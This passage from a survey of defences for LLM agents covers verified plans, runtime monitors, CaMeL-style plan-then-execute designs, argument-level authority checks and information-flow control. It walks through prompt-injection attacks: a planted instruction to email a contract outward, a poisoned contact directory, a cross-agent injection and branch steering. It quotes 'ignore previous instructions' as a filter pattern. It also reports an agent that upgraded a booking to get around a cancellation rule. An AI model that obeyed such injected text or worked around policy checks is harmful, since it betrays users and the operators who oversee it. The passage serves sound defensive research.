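Dafny, an automated program verifier, then tries to prove three properties of the plan.

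Every tool call must satisfy the precondition P in the tool's contract. For a call with arguments v, the verifier must prove Σ(s) ∧ g ⇒ P(v).

**Progress** means that the plan never gets stuck. Each intermediate node s must be reachable, so Σ(s) must be satisfiable. At least one guard must always hold there, so Σ(s) must imply g₁ ∨ … ∨ gₙ. The guards hrs ≤ 24 and hrs > 24 cover every case. If the second were hrs > 48, the plan would have no next step for a 30-hour-old booking, and the proof would fail.

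**Policy compliance.** Every rule must hold at every node where the plan can end.

### Rejecting the cancellation plan

The faulty plan passes the progress check, but it breaks the rule about flown flights. To detect this, the verifier keeps records that exist only in the proof. They consist of a step counter, a log of calls for each tool that the rules mention, and a note of which tools' results contributed to each variable. Let K be the log of cancellations and F the log of `NoFlown` calls. The rule then becomes a statement about the two logs:

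for every i with 0 ≤ i < |K|, there is a j with 0 ≤ j < |F| such that F[j].step < K[i].step, F[j].rid = K[i].rid and F[j].result = true.

On the path to `NOT_PERMITTED`, the plan cancels nothing, so K is empty and the statement is trivially true. On the path to `DONE`, K has one entry. No node on that path calls `NoFlown`, so F is empty, and the statement requires a j with 0 ≤ j < 0, which does not exist. Dafny therefore reports an error. Soteria rejects the plan and returns the failed rule to the model, which writes another version.

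Repairing the plan requires both a call to `NoFlown` and a guard that allows the cancellation only if the call returns true. Without the guard, the plan could break the rule by cancelling after the tool returns false.

In the main experiments, the model could retry up to eight times. If no version passes every check, Soteria uses the one that came closest and warns the agent about the rules it couldn't prove.

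### Recovering from a blocked call

By default, the agent sees the plan as a list of remaining steps and may still call any tool. Soteria shortens the list as results arrive. For instance, once the booking turns out to be 26 hours old, Soteria removes the cancellation branch.

Suppose the agent departs from a corrected plan and tries to cancel before checking for flown flights. The monitor adds the proposed call to the trace, finds no earlier `NoFlown` call, and blocks the cancellation with a message that names the missing step. The agent then calls `NoFlown`, which returns true, and retries the cancellation, which the monitor allows. The monitor doesn't need a theorem prover at this stage because it only searches the recorded calls. If a tool returns a result that violates its contract, Soteria aborts the run, because the proofs relied on that contract.

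After a refusal, the agent can use the list of steps to decide what to do next. If no remaining branch of the plan applies, it has to work out an alternative itself. A stricter mode permits only the calls that the plan allows next, which would block harmless extra calls, such as looking up a second reservation the user asked about in passing.

### Results on 207 tasks

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 50 airline and 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench, and 43 tasks from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long jobs involving files, documents and other software. They compared Soteria with an unguarded agent, NeMo Guardrails, AgentSpec, and another runtime monitor called Agent Behavioral Contracts. A task counted as a success only if the agent completed it without breaking a rule.

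No run with Soteria broke a rule. The best result for any alternative was 93.0% of runs without a violation, on one benchmark with one model. Soteria's success rate was 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points higher than the best alternative's. The table gives percentages of tasks, and its last column also counts tasks that an agent completed while breaking a rule.

| Benchmark and model | Soteria | Best alternative, no rule broken | Best alternative, all completed tasks |
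|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-5.4-mini | 60.0 | 50.0 | 60.0 |
| Airline, Gemini 3 Flash | 62.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 |
| Airline, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.0 | 30.0 | 58.0 |
| Airline, Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.0 | 56.0 | 70.0 |
| Retail, GPT-5.4-mini | 35.1 | 20.2 | 28.1 |
| Retail, Gemini 3 Flash | 45.6 | 38.6 | 42.1 |
| Retail, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.1 | 31.6 | 38.6 |
| Retail, Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.4 | 46.5 | 53.5 |
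| Toolathlon, GPT-5.4-mini | 11.6 | 2.3 | 11.6 |
| Toolathlon, Gemini 3 Flash | 16.3 | 2.3 | 16.3 |
| Toolathlon, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.3 | 4.7 | 20.9 |
| Toolathlon, Claude Opus 4.6 | 18.6 | 11.6 | 30.2 |

Much of Soteria's lead depends on excluding tasks completed by breaking a rule. When all completed tasks are counted, Soteria never completed more than the best alternative on Toolathlon, and its completion rate was 11.6 percentage points lower with the two Claude models. In retail, it still led with every model.

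The largest gain, with Opus in retail, seems to come from the plan serving as instructions. Without Soteria, Opus often gathered everything it needed but didn't make the required change. In one task, it looked up the customer, the order and the products in 11 calls, then transferred the customer to a human instead of exchanging the item. Opus made the required change in only 57% of the tasks that needed one, compared with all of them when it had a plan that named the change.

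### What the proof and the monitor contributed

To measure each component's effect, He and colleagues started with a single unverified plan and added one component at a time. They used the 50 airline tasks and two of the models. All columns except the last two are percentages of tasks, and costs are in US dollars per task.

| Model | Configuration | Completed | Completed, no rule broken | No rule broken | Violations | Cost |
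|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | Unverified plan | 54 | 44 | 74 | 13 | 0.102 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | + verification | 56 | 46 | 80 | 10 | 0.150 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | + sub-plans | 54 | 50 | 80 | 12 | 0.149 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | + monitor | 60 | 60 | 100 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Unverified plan | 58 | 32 | 54 | 27 | 0.112 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | + verification | 56 | 32 | 56 | 24 | 0.150 |
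| Gemini 3 Flash | + sub-plans | 62 | 38 | 58 | 22 | 0.120 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | + monitor | 62 | 62 | 100 | 0 | 0.134 |

Verification alone raised conformance, the share of runs that broke no rule, only from 74% to 80% with GPT and from 54% to 56% with Gemini. Once GPT had sub-plans, 65 of its 68 plans passed every check, but a fifth of its runs still broke a rule, so departures from the plan probably explain most of the remaining violations.

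Sub-plans helped mainly by making plans easier to prove. They reduced the median plan from 11 nodes to 8. Without them, only 38 of 60 plans passed, and plans that failed to satisfy a rule tended to keep failing on retries because the model had to redesign them. With sub-plans, most of the remaining failures were syntax errors, which the model could fix.

The monitor raised conformance to 100% with both models and accounted for most of the gain in success. Gemini completed 62% of tasks with or without the monitor, so its 24-point gain in success came entirely from completing tasks within the rules.

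He and colleagues didn't test Soteria's monitor without a verified plan, so the experiment can't show how much the proof adds to the monitor. AgentSpec offers only a rough comparison. They translated their rules into its format, and with GPT it reached 50% success and 84% conformance. The violations suggest that the translation didn't fully preserve some rules, so testing AgentSpec is not equivalent to testing Soteria's monitor alone.

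### How much the 100% means

He and colleagues measured conformance against the same rules that Soteria's monitor enforces. Of the 98 rules, 96 restrict when the agent may make a call or with what arguments, so violating them is impossible by design. The other two require the agent to read a file back after writing or editing it. These are liveness properties, which blocking can't enforce, so the absence of violations of these two rules shows how the agents behaved.

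The monitor can't check whether the rules match the airline's policy. In one run without Soteria, an agent upgraded a booking to business class to make it eligible for cancellation, then cancelled it. He et al. describe the upgrade as a workaround that the policy doesn't permit, but none of the 24 published airline rules forbids it. An agent would therefore count as fully conformant if it upgraded the booking, looked it up again, confirmed that the passenger had flown none of the flights and then cancelled.

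Other published rules have similar gaps. The airline pays $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one, but the printed formula accepts either amount in either case. A database rule requires every deletion query to contain the word WHERE, but a query ending in "WHERE 1 = 1" satisfies the rule and still deletes every row.

He and colleagues found some errors of this kind while auditing the results, and they corrected wrongly encoded rules and added missing ones. These changes improved the rules but also partly fitted them to the tasks used to evaluate the system. New tasks would probably expose more gaps.

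The Toolathlon comparison needs particular caution. He et al. chose 43 of its 108 tasks, all from terminal work, file management and document editing. Many of the rules for these tasks describe careful habits, such as listing a directory before writing to it. In one run without Soteria, Gemini used two calls to fetch experiment results and write them to a file. This broke three rules, so the run counted as a failure whether or not the file was correct.

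The main results also come from a single attempt at each task. He and colleagues repeated the airline tests five times with GPT-5.4-mini and, to save money, allowed three planning retries instead of eight. Soteria's average success rate was 50.8% (95% confidence interval 46.3–55.3%), and AgentSpec's was 48.0% (45.5–50.5%). The intervals overlap, so Soteria's advantage in success rate may be small or absent for this model. Soteria still had no violations, while AgentSpec averaged 4.4 per run of the benchmark.

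All four models came out in 2025 or early 2026, and the researchers set them to low reasoning effort where that option existed. Stronger models may break fewer rules unaided, leaving the monitor less to correct. They might also write better plans, as the large gains with Opus suggest.

On the airline and retail tasks, Soteria cost 1.7 to 6.7 times as much as an unguarded agent because it writes a new plan at every turn of the conversation. On Toolathlon, where each task needs only one plan, Soteria cost less than the unguarded agent with all four models. With Opus, the cost per task fell from $0.97 to $0.43.

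### What has to be fixed in advance

Soteria needs contracts and rules for each domain, but the agent can write a new plan for each task. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) requires the whole workflow to exist before deployment. It extracts a graph from software written with any of four common agent frameworks. In one example, a developer adds a step that drafts replies to ordinary emails but forgets to connect it to the step that sends them. A monitor would have nothing to block, because the agent just stops. A search of the graph finds the dead end immediately.

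Agentproof checks rules about order by turning each one into an automaton much like Schneider's. It pairs every node of the graph with every state of the automaton and searches for a path that ends in a violation. A graph with |V| nodes and an automaton with |Q| states produce at most |V| × |Q| pairs, so the search is fast.

Agentproof's search ignores the conditions on branches, so it may raise a false alarm about a path that can't occur. If a workflow tests the age of a booking twice, for example, the search includes the path on which the booking is recent at the first test and old at the second. Agentproof can also miss problems. As Xavier and colleagues define it, the rule that a review must follow a draft fails only if a second draft comes before the review, so a workflow that drafts one email and ends without a review would pass. In one framework, the tool identifies human approval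 steps by looking for "human" in their names.

Xavier and colleagues tested Agentproof on 18 workflows that they had written themselves, some with deliberate faults. It found structural defects in 5, and 10 lacked a human approval step. The test shows that Agentproof detects such faults, but it doesn't measure how common they are in practice. Agentproof's result no longer applies if software changes the workflow graph during execution. An ordinary agent loop has little to check in advance, because the agent may call any tool after any other.

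*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) fixes the policy before execution but not the agent's plan. A language model turns a security request into a Python function that checks proposed actions, and writes formal conditions that the function must meet. After clarifying the request and running tests, the system uses a program verifier to prove {C_pre} p {C_post}, which means that if the preconditions hold before the function p runs, the postconditions hold when it finishes. The function then monitors the agent's actions during execution.

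The proof doesn't cover the function's arguments, which another language model extracts from the agent's text during execution. In an example from the published instructions for this step, the agent wants to email alex@example.com and someone named Dona Jhonson. The expected output lists alex@example.com and dona@example.com, although the text contains no address for Dona. A proved rule about permitted recipients would then be applied to a guessed address. The same step might pick the wrong Maria in the office task.

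On the ASB benchmark, attacks succeeded between 50% and 64% of the time against four undefended models and never against VeriGuard. But a simple language-model judge with the same information also stopped every attack. Agents completed more of their real tasks with VeriGuard than with the judge, for example 63.3% instead of 40.2% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Formal verification can't explain the security result, because attack success had already reached zero before Miculicich and colleagues added it.

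Their comparison of responses to a violation does support giving a blocked agent some guidance. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, blocking only the offending tool call prevented every attack, but the agent completed 44.6% of its tasks. Explaining the violation and requesting a new plan instead raised completion to 62.1%, but 11.9% of attacks succeeded. Blocking the call and also requesting a new plan with an explanation prevented every attack, with 63.3% completion.

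*VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for everyday planning, such as cooking a dinner or organising a week. The system has fixed templates for six kinds of rule, such as a rule that events must happen in a certain order. GPT-4 fits the user's requirements into the templates and translates the resulting formulas back into English for the user to confirm. A model checker, a program that searches all the states a system can reach, then tests the proposed plan.

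The user can also set how strictly each rule applies. A lower setting makes VeriPlan less likely to check the rule at all, which is reasonable for a preference about dinner but not for a security policy. A language model also translates the plan itself for the checker, and the user doesn't confirm that translation. In a study with 12 participants, Lee and colleagues found that the full system improved the perceived quality of the plans and users' satisfaction, but neither measure shows whether the translations were correct.

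| System | Fixed before the task | What the check covers | Enforcement during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentproof | the workflow graph and the rules | every path through the graph | optional monitor for the rules about order |
| VeriGuard | the policy function | the function, but not its inputs | the function judges each action |
| VeriPlan | the rule templates | one proposed plan | none |
| Soteria | contracts, rules and a library of sub-plans | every path through a new plan | a monitor checks each call |

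### Rules that change meaning in translation

All four systems rely on formal rules that somebody has to derive from ordinary language. Dantas and colleagues consider this step the bottleneck of the whole field. They cite *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark in which 24.8% and 34.2% of translations had the right meaning. In it, a model translates English descriptions of planning problems about stacking blocks, moving balls between rooms or painting tiles into the planning language PDDL.

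Two correct translations can look different, so Zuo and colleagues wrote a program to compare their meaning. It adds every fact that a goal implies but doesn't state, converts both versions into graphs, and tests whether the graphs match. Of GPT-4o's translations, 96.1% had valid syntax and 94.4% described a problem that a planner could solve, but only 24.8% described the right problem. Most of the wrong translations would therefore have produced a working plan for the wrong task. The 34.2% figure is for a different model, Gemma 2 27B, after training on examples from the benchmark.

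These figures are old, since both models date from 2024, and they exaggerate the difficulty of translating rules. Many of the errors came from declaring object types in domains that had none, and scores rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored those errors. The benchmark also tests descriptions of whole planning problems rather than policy rules.

Newer results are much better, but on an easier task. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) tested six models on goals that video-game testers had written informally. Every model translated more than 92% correctly, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 96%. The models had to translate only the goals, so their scores aren't directly comparable with those in the earlier study. Models have certainly become better at planning itself. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art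 Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 planning tasks, compared with 234 for the best conventional planner and none for GPT-3.5.

Human review would still be necessary even if each of Soteria's 24 airline rules had an independent 96% chance of being right, because the chance of all 24 being right would be 0.96²⁴, or about 38%. For open-ended domains, Dantas and colleagues found no study with an error rate below 10%.

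Measuring the errors is also difficult, because it requires a correct version and a way to compare meanings. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026) uses six conventional planning domains but can compare meanings only in the three that Planetarium covers. It compares structure in the other three.

Human reviewers can also miss an error when the formula looks plausible. One of VeriPlan's templates translates the requirement to collect the children from school at four o'clock on weekdays. The printed formula uses the operator F, which means "now or at some later time", so a plan to collect them at nine in the evening satisfies it. A parent who saw only the English version would probably approve the rule.

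## Holding execution to the declared sequence of steps

Writing rules for a whole airline or shop is slow, and translating them into formulas introduces errors. A system can avoid much of this work by using the declared plan as the rule and allowing the agent to take only the declared steps, in the declared order. Engineers have long protected ordinary programs in a similar way, by restricting them to the paths their own code allows.

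### Control-flow integrity

Many attacks on software exploit a flaw that lets the attacker write to the program's memory. Some of that memory contains addresses that determine which instruction runs next. An attacker who overwrites one of these addresses can make the program run a function its author never meant to run at that point. *Control-Flow Integrity* (Abadi, Budiu and colleagues, 2005) proposed a defence that requires execution to follow a path in a graph computed beforehand, for example by analysing the program's code.

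Most jumps in a program have a fixed destination, so a static check is enough for them. Computed jumps take their destination from memory, so the program has to check them at run time. Abadi and colleagues illustrate this with a function, `sort2`, that sorts two lists in opposite orders. It calls a general function, `sort`, first on list `a` and then on list `b`, each time passing the address of a comparison function, `lt` (less than) for `a` and `gt` (greater than) for `b`. The defence writes an identifying number at each place where a computed jump may land.

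| Computed jump | Permitted destinations | Number |
|---|---|---|
| `sort` calls the comparison function | the start of `lt` or of `gt` | 17 |
| `lt` or `gt` returns | the point in `sort` just after the comparison | 23 |
| `sort` returns | the point in `sort2` after either call | 55 |

Before each of these jumps, the program compares the number at the destination with the expected number, and stops if they differ. If an attacker replaces the address of `lt` with that of a function that runs system commands, the program stops before `sort` jumps there, because that function doesn't start with 17.

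The graph still allows some wrong paths. Both return points in `sort2` have the number 55, so an attacker could make the first call to `sort` return to the point after the second call, and the program would never sort `b`. The attacker could also make `sort` use `gt` on the list `a`. To prevent the wrong return, Abadi and colleagues add a protected record of which call is in progress. Making two copies of `sort`, each with its own return point, would also prevent it, but duplicating every function this way would make a program enormous. In Abadi and colleagues' implementation, a computed call may go to any function whose address the program uses as a value, and a large program can have a great many of these. Even a very coarse graph stops jumps into the middle of a function, which some attacks need.

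The defence rests on three assumptions: the identifying numbers appear nowhere else in the code, the program can't change its own code, and it can't execute data. If they hold, the program stays within the graph even when the attacker controls all of its data memory. On standard benchmarks, protected programs took 16% longer to run on average. Abadi and colleagues also examined some well-known attacks by hand and concluded that the defence would have stopped all but the Nimda worm and a few like it. Those attacks fed programs input that they parsed incorrectly, which led them to launch something dangerous.

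### Attacks that stay on the path

An attacker who controls a program's data may not need to change the sequence of steps it runs. For example, a server checks a user's password, stores the user's identity in memory, and looks it up whenever the user requests a file. If an attacker changes the stored identity to the administrator's, the server runs its normal code but treats the user as the administrator.

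People had known about such attacks for years but generally thought them rare in real software. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2005), in *Non-Control-Data Attacks Are Realistic Threats*, built working examples against several kinds of widely used server. The attacks changed users' identities, configuration settings, input that the server had already checked, or the stored result of a decision such as whether to accept a login. Each did as much damage as an attack that diverted the program through the same flaw. Chen and colleagues suspected that attackers preferred to divert programs only because it was easier and required less knowledge of each program, and that they would switch if defences blocked that method. Chong (2025), in *Non-control-Data Attacks and Defenses*, still judged that the threat had not received enough attention.

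One response is to constrain data as well as jumps. *Securing software by enforcing data-flow integrity* observes that almost all attacks on vulnerable software write data to places the programmer didn't intend. Where a value came from matters even more for agents.

### Planning before reading

Prompt injection uses data to change what an agent does next. Narisetty and colleagues compare it with SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form becomes part of a database command. Programmers solved that problem with parameterised queries, which fix the structure of the command before inserting the user's text. Similarly, in a plan-then-execute design, the agent writes its plan from the user's request before it reads any untrusted content, and the harness then runs the plan. Content that arrives later can't add a tool call or reorder the planned ones.

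Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) define this requirement in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*. A *control-flow plan* is a program written in advance that uses the tools' results to determine which tools the agent calls and in what order. An agent satisfies control-flow integrity if its execution stays within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. A file's contents may then determine which of the plan's branches the agent follows, but they can't add a new branch.

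The definition counts tool descriptions as trusted information, but descriptions of tools from strangers may not be trustworthy. *SPA* (2026) describes a system, ACE, that addresses this by planning with abstract tools, such as "something that sends a message", and then matching them to installed tools. Soteria's optional strict mode also holds an agent to its plan, but Soteria writes a new plan at each turn of a conversation, and the agent may have read untrusted text by then.

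### How CaMeL runs a plan

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) divides the work between two language models and an interpreter. The planning model reads the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads untrusted text and extracts what the program needs. The interpreter runs the program, makes the tool calls and stores the results in variables, whose contents the planning model never sees.

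For the office task, the planning model might write:

```python
older = read_file("old.txt")
newer = read_file("new.txt")
summary = ask_quarantined_model(
    f"Summarise the changes: {older} {newer}")
address = look_up_contact("Maria")
send_email(to=address, body=summary)
```

The quarantined model reads the invisible instruction to send a full copy of the contract to an outside address, but it can't send email, and the program contains only one call to `send_email`. The instruction could at most distort the summary. Qu and colleagues therefore credit CaMeL with fully protecting the agent's instructions and data flows, but not its judgements.

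The interpreter also labels each value with its sources and the people who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy function checks the arguments and their labels, then allows or denies the call. CaMeL calls these labels "capabilities", a term TACIT uses instead for references to resources.

According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo tasks with OpenAI's o3 model, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. *DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger overhead with a weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, where CaMeL used about seven times as many tokens as an undefended agent. No attack on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed 35.4% of tasks under attack, compared with 48.3% without a defence.

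### The right steps with the wrong address

Suppose an attacker has changed Maria's entry in the outside firm's contact directory. The agent reads both versions, summarises them, looks up Maria and emails the summary to the address it finds, which is the attacker's. It has made every declared call in the declared order. The attack is the agent's equivalent of changing the stored identity on a server, and control-flow integrity can't prevent it.

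CaMeL's policies can block the email to the attacker if somebody has set them up to do so. If the contract's label lists Maria's real address among its permitted readers, the summary inherits that restriction, and the interpreter won't send it to the attacker. But whoever wrote the label must already have had the right address. Peters-Gill and colleagues used CaMeL without such policies in their experiments, so their security results cover only attacks that change the agent's path.

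A different policy examines where the address came from instead of what it is. Nikolaou and colleagues give an example much like the office task, in which a program reads the messages in a chat channel, has the quarantined model find Bob's email address in them, and sends Bob the time of a meeting. Anyone who can post in the channel could supply a false address. Their system, CaMeLoT, checks CaMeL's programs before they run. It converts each one into a finite-state machine, marks every variable with the kind of source it came from, and uses a model checker to test rules such as:

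AG(call_send_direct_msg → recipient_trusted)

AG means "in every state on every path", so the rule requires a trusted recipient whenever the program sends a direct message. Bob's address comes from the quarantined model, which has the lowest trust level in CaMeLoT, so the program breaks the rule and shouldn't run. The office program would fail a similar rule for email even when the directory is correct, because the check can establish that an outsider chose the address but not whether the outsider chose honestly.

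If a program omits an approval that the policy requires, CaMeL detects the omission only when execution reaches the step that needs the approval, perhaps after a long analysis. CaMeLoT, like Soteria, detects the omission before any tool runs and sends the plan back for repair.

### Where each argument comes from

The office task needs a way to accept an address from the directory without accepting every address in it. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes a method, abbreviated CXI, that checks each proposed tool call just before execution and requires separate authority for different parts of the call.

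CXI distinguishes trusted information, such as the user's request and the company's policy, from *writable context*, which is anything an attacker could have written or influenced. It treats any argument that helps determine the side effect, such as a recipient, a file path or an approval, as a *protected field*. Writable context can fill a protected field only through a *typed release*, in which trusted code validates a value and approves it for that one field. For the email to Maria, the checks might work as follows.

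1. **The recipient.** The directory's answer is writable context. Trusted code compares it with a staff list that the company controls, and releases it only if it matches. The attacker's address doesn't match, so CXI rejects the call.
2. **The body.** The summary may pass as plain data, because the mail server doesn't act on its contents. If another agent later reads the email, that agent must treat the summary as writable context again.
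3. **The call itself.** The agent needs permission to send this email now, and CXI marks the permission as spent once it has used it. Sending the same email forty times would take forty permissions.

CXI ties all these approvals to a record of the exact action. If the address changes after the check, the record no longer matches and the email isn't sent. This closes the gap that Chen and colleagues exploited when they changed a server's input after validation.

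CXI checks what influenced a choice as well as where the characters came from. An agent might hold two trusted addresses, Maria's and a supplier's, and an instruction in the contract might lead it to use the supplier's. A check that looks only at the address would accept it, but CXI rejects it because it treats the choice as coming from the contract. With an open-weight model, the harness can enforce this by having the model generate each protected field separately, from a prompt that contains only trusted information and values released for that field. Commercial models don't expose enough of their internal workings for this kind of check, so with them the harness can only control and record what it puts in each prompt.

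When the whole content of a payload matters, as with a code change, trusted code must approve the exact change the tool will make. Santos-Grueiro tested this on 400 runs of coding agents. No unauthorised field, change or call got through, and the agents completed 231 of the tasks safely. In 73 of the other runs, the software couldn't parse the agent's output. In 61, CXI authorised no change, and in 35 it authorised a change that didn't complete the task.

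"Unauthorised" here means contrary to the policy that CXI enforces, so, as with Soteria, the absence of violations is little evidence that the policy is right. Somebody has to classify every argument of every tool. Santos-Grueiro's policies covered 24 tool endpoints with 149 fields, and a review of the first versions found 18 faults, half of them serious. Some of the faults let natural-language text count as an approval. In the office task, a validator that accepted any address at the company would still let the agent write to the wrong Maria.

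### A model that judges departures

CaMeL doesn't let an agent depart from its plan, while DRIFT, by Li and colleagues, allows departures that a language model approves. Before the agent reads anything, DRIFT's planning model lists the tool calls the task should need and the conditions their arguments should meet. If the user wants a flight from Paris to London, for example, an injected instruction to book one from London to New York uses the planned tool but fails the check on its arguments.

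When the agent attempts a call outside the plan, DRIFT allows it if the tool only reads data. If the tool changes data or affects an outside party, the model judges whether the call fits the user's request. DRIFT adds approved calls to the plan and refers the others to the user. Before the agent stores a tool's result, another model removes any instructions in it that conflict with the user's request.

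Li and colleagues measured what each part contributed on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent. The figures are percentages.

| Configuration | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 63.6 | 48.3 | 30.7 |
| Fixed plan | 43.2 | 36.2 | 2.1 |
| + judging departures | 58.5 | 45.8 | 5.4 |
| + removing instructions | 57.3 | 50.9 | 1.4 |

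The fixed plan prevented most attacks but left the agent unable to do about a third of the tasks it could otherwise do. Letting the agent depart from the plan restored most of those tasks but more than doubled the attacker's success rate. Removing injected instructions lowered that rate again, but this relies on a model recognising them, and adaptive attackers have usually beaten that kind of defence. Li and colleagues tried two adaptive attacks on this defence, and about 2% succeeded, but neither targeted the model that judges departures.

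The exception for read-only tools is also too generous. A search of the contact directory changes nothing, so DRIFT would probably allow an unplanned one. If an injected instruction led the agent to search for the contract price, the outside firm would learn the price.

### Tasks that need reading first

Some requests, such as "Carry out the actions listed in the meeting notes", can't be planned in advance because the agent has to read something to find out what to do. Others seem plannable, but the need for another step becomes apparent only after a tool returns its result. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most of the tasks CaMeL failed were of this second kind, and the program had no branch for the extra step. In other cases, an agent asked for data about one machine or period and received data about a similar one. An ordinary agent might have noticed the mismatch, but the program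 was already written and continued with the wrong data.

Li and colleagues found that the fixed plan's success rate fell sharply once a task needed three or more steps. They also tried AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks. CaMeL completed none of them, and the other defences, including DRIFT, also did poorly.

GPT-4o-mini is an old and weak model, and stronger models anticipate more. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on 112 industrial maintenance tasks, with several agents working together on each task. Running every agent under CaMeL reduced the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. CaMeL's planning model also needs the format of each tool's results in advance, so the researchers first had to add it to the tool descriptions.

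A planner can prepare for surprises by adding branches, but the plan starts to resemble a coarse graph of jumps. Suppose the user asks the agent to email Maria if the new version of the contract changes the price, and otherwise to tell the supplier that the company accepts. Misleading text in the contract could make the quarantined model report that the price is unchanged, and the agent would accept the supplier's terms. The attacker would have chosen which of the two user-approved branches the agent followed. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this *branch steering* and shows that it applies to agents that operate a computer through its screen, where a doctored image or web page can trigger the harmful branch. Tool policies help little there because a click has no fixed meaning for a policy to refer to.

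The alternative is to let the agent plan again after reading untrusted text. If the planning model receives that text, the text can steer the new plan just as it would steer an agent with no plan. Without the text, the model has little new information with which to improve the plan. DRIFT's results quantify this compromise, and each further departure from the plan that it permits gives an attacker another chance to steer the agent.

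### Replanning by delegation

An agent can replan even if nobody decided to allow it. In many systems, one agent delegates parts of a task to other agents, and each of them writes its own plan from the message it receives.

Peters-Gill and colleagues built such a system from three agents, each running CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants' details to Julie on Slack. One agent queried the database, where the researchers had planted an instruction to email the details to an outside address. The instruction changed neither that agent's program nor the coordinating agent's. But the coordinating agent put the summary into its message to the third agent, which sent notifications. The third agent's planning model treated the whole message, including the planted instruction, as its user's request and added an email to the attacker.

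Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If users can ask an agent to pass one tool's result to another tool or agent, any system of two or more agents with a tool that returns untrusted data violates control-flow integrity, even if each agent satisfies it individually. Their remedy splits each message into a set of variables and an instruction, and the receiving planner reads only the instruction. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's result, though it can miss some indirect dependencies.

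They tested this on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and none with the split messages. Most of the benefit therefore came from protecting the agents individually, at least against these attacks, which weren't designed to cross from one agent to another. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any defence, so the averages mostly reflect older models. The split messages reduced task completion on the maintenance benchmark by a further 3.2 percentage points.

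### Where the analogy with machine code fails

The name "control-flow integrity" is now also used for defences that have no graph of permitted steps. *Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (Alam, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that examines a prompt before it reaches the model. The filter ranks the parts of the prompt by authority, from system instructions down to retrieved documents, and searches the lower-ranked parts for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" and for text that imitates a higher-ranked part. It intercepted all 100 attacks and none of the 50 harmless requests in a benchmark that the researchers wrote themselves. It might well miss an attack worded as a polite request, such as one to send a copy of the contract "for the archive", because the request contains none of the published phrases.

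Alam and colleagues say they use the original idea "as inspiration rather than as a direct theoretical transfer", because assembling a prompt is less formal than executing a program. The same caution applies, to a lesser extent, to CaMeL. Abadi and colleagues could assume that a program never runs data as code, because processors enforce the separation. A language model has no such separation, since it reads instructions and data as one stream of text. CaMeL recreates the separation by keeping untrusted text away from the planning model, but the separation is lost as soon as some of that text reaches a planner, as happened with the job applicants.

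A path through tool calls also constrains an agent less than a path through machine instructions constrains a program. One call to `send_email` can do very different things depending on its arguments, and an attacker can influence those without a memory flaw or detailed knowledge of the software, simply by writing a false address where the agent will look for one. Attacks on data are the obvious choice against an agent with a fixed plan, although they were the harder option against servers in 2005.

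Finally, the graph for an ordinary program comes from the code its author wrote, whereas an agent's plan comes from a model's reading of a request. The interpreter enforces that plan even if the model misunderstood the request. If the planning model writes `look_up_contact("Mario")`, the summary will go to Mario, even if the user meant someone else.

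## Tracking information before and during execution

An agent can follow a correct plan, use the right address and still disclose a secret. Suppose the company decides that Maria must not find out whether the contract contains an exclusivity clause. The user doesn't know this and asks the agent to email her "Please call me" if the clause is there, and to do nothing otherwise. The email contains nothing from the contract, but if Maria knows about the arrangement, she can infer from an email that the clause exists and from the absence of one that it doesn't.

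### Explicit and implicit flows

An *explicit flow* passes information by copying a value or computing with it, as when the agent summarises the contract. An *implicit flow* passes information through whether or when an action happens, as with "Please call me". *Dynamic vs. Static Flow-Sensitive Security Analysis* (Russo and Sabelfeld, 2010) gives a one-line example of each. `public := secret` is an explicit flow. `if secret then public := 1` is an implicit flow, because anyone who knows the earlier value of `public` may be able to tell whether the program changed it.

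*Noninterference* rules out both kinds of flow. It requires that a program's public outputs not depend on its secret inputs:

for all starting states σ₁ and σ₂ that agree on every public input, P(σ₁) and P(σ₂) have the same public outputs.

The definition compares two runs, so a single trace can't show whether a program satisfies it. Le Guernic, Banerjee and colleagues (2006), in *Automata-based Confidentiality Monitoring*, illustrate this with two tiny programs, in which h is secret, x is public and `skip` does nothing:

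```
(a)  if h then x := 1 else skip
(b)  if h then skip   else skip
```

When h is false, both programs do the same thing. Yet program (a) leaks h, since x would have become 1 if h had been true, and program (b) can't leak anything. As with the Secret File Policy, a monitor that receives only the steps of one run can't distinguish the two programs.

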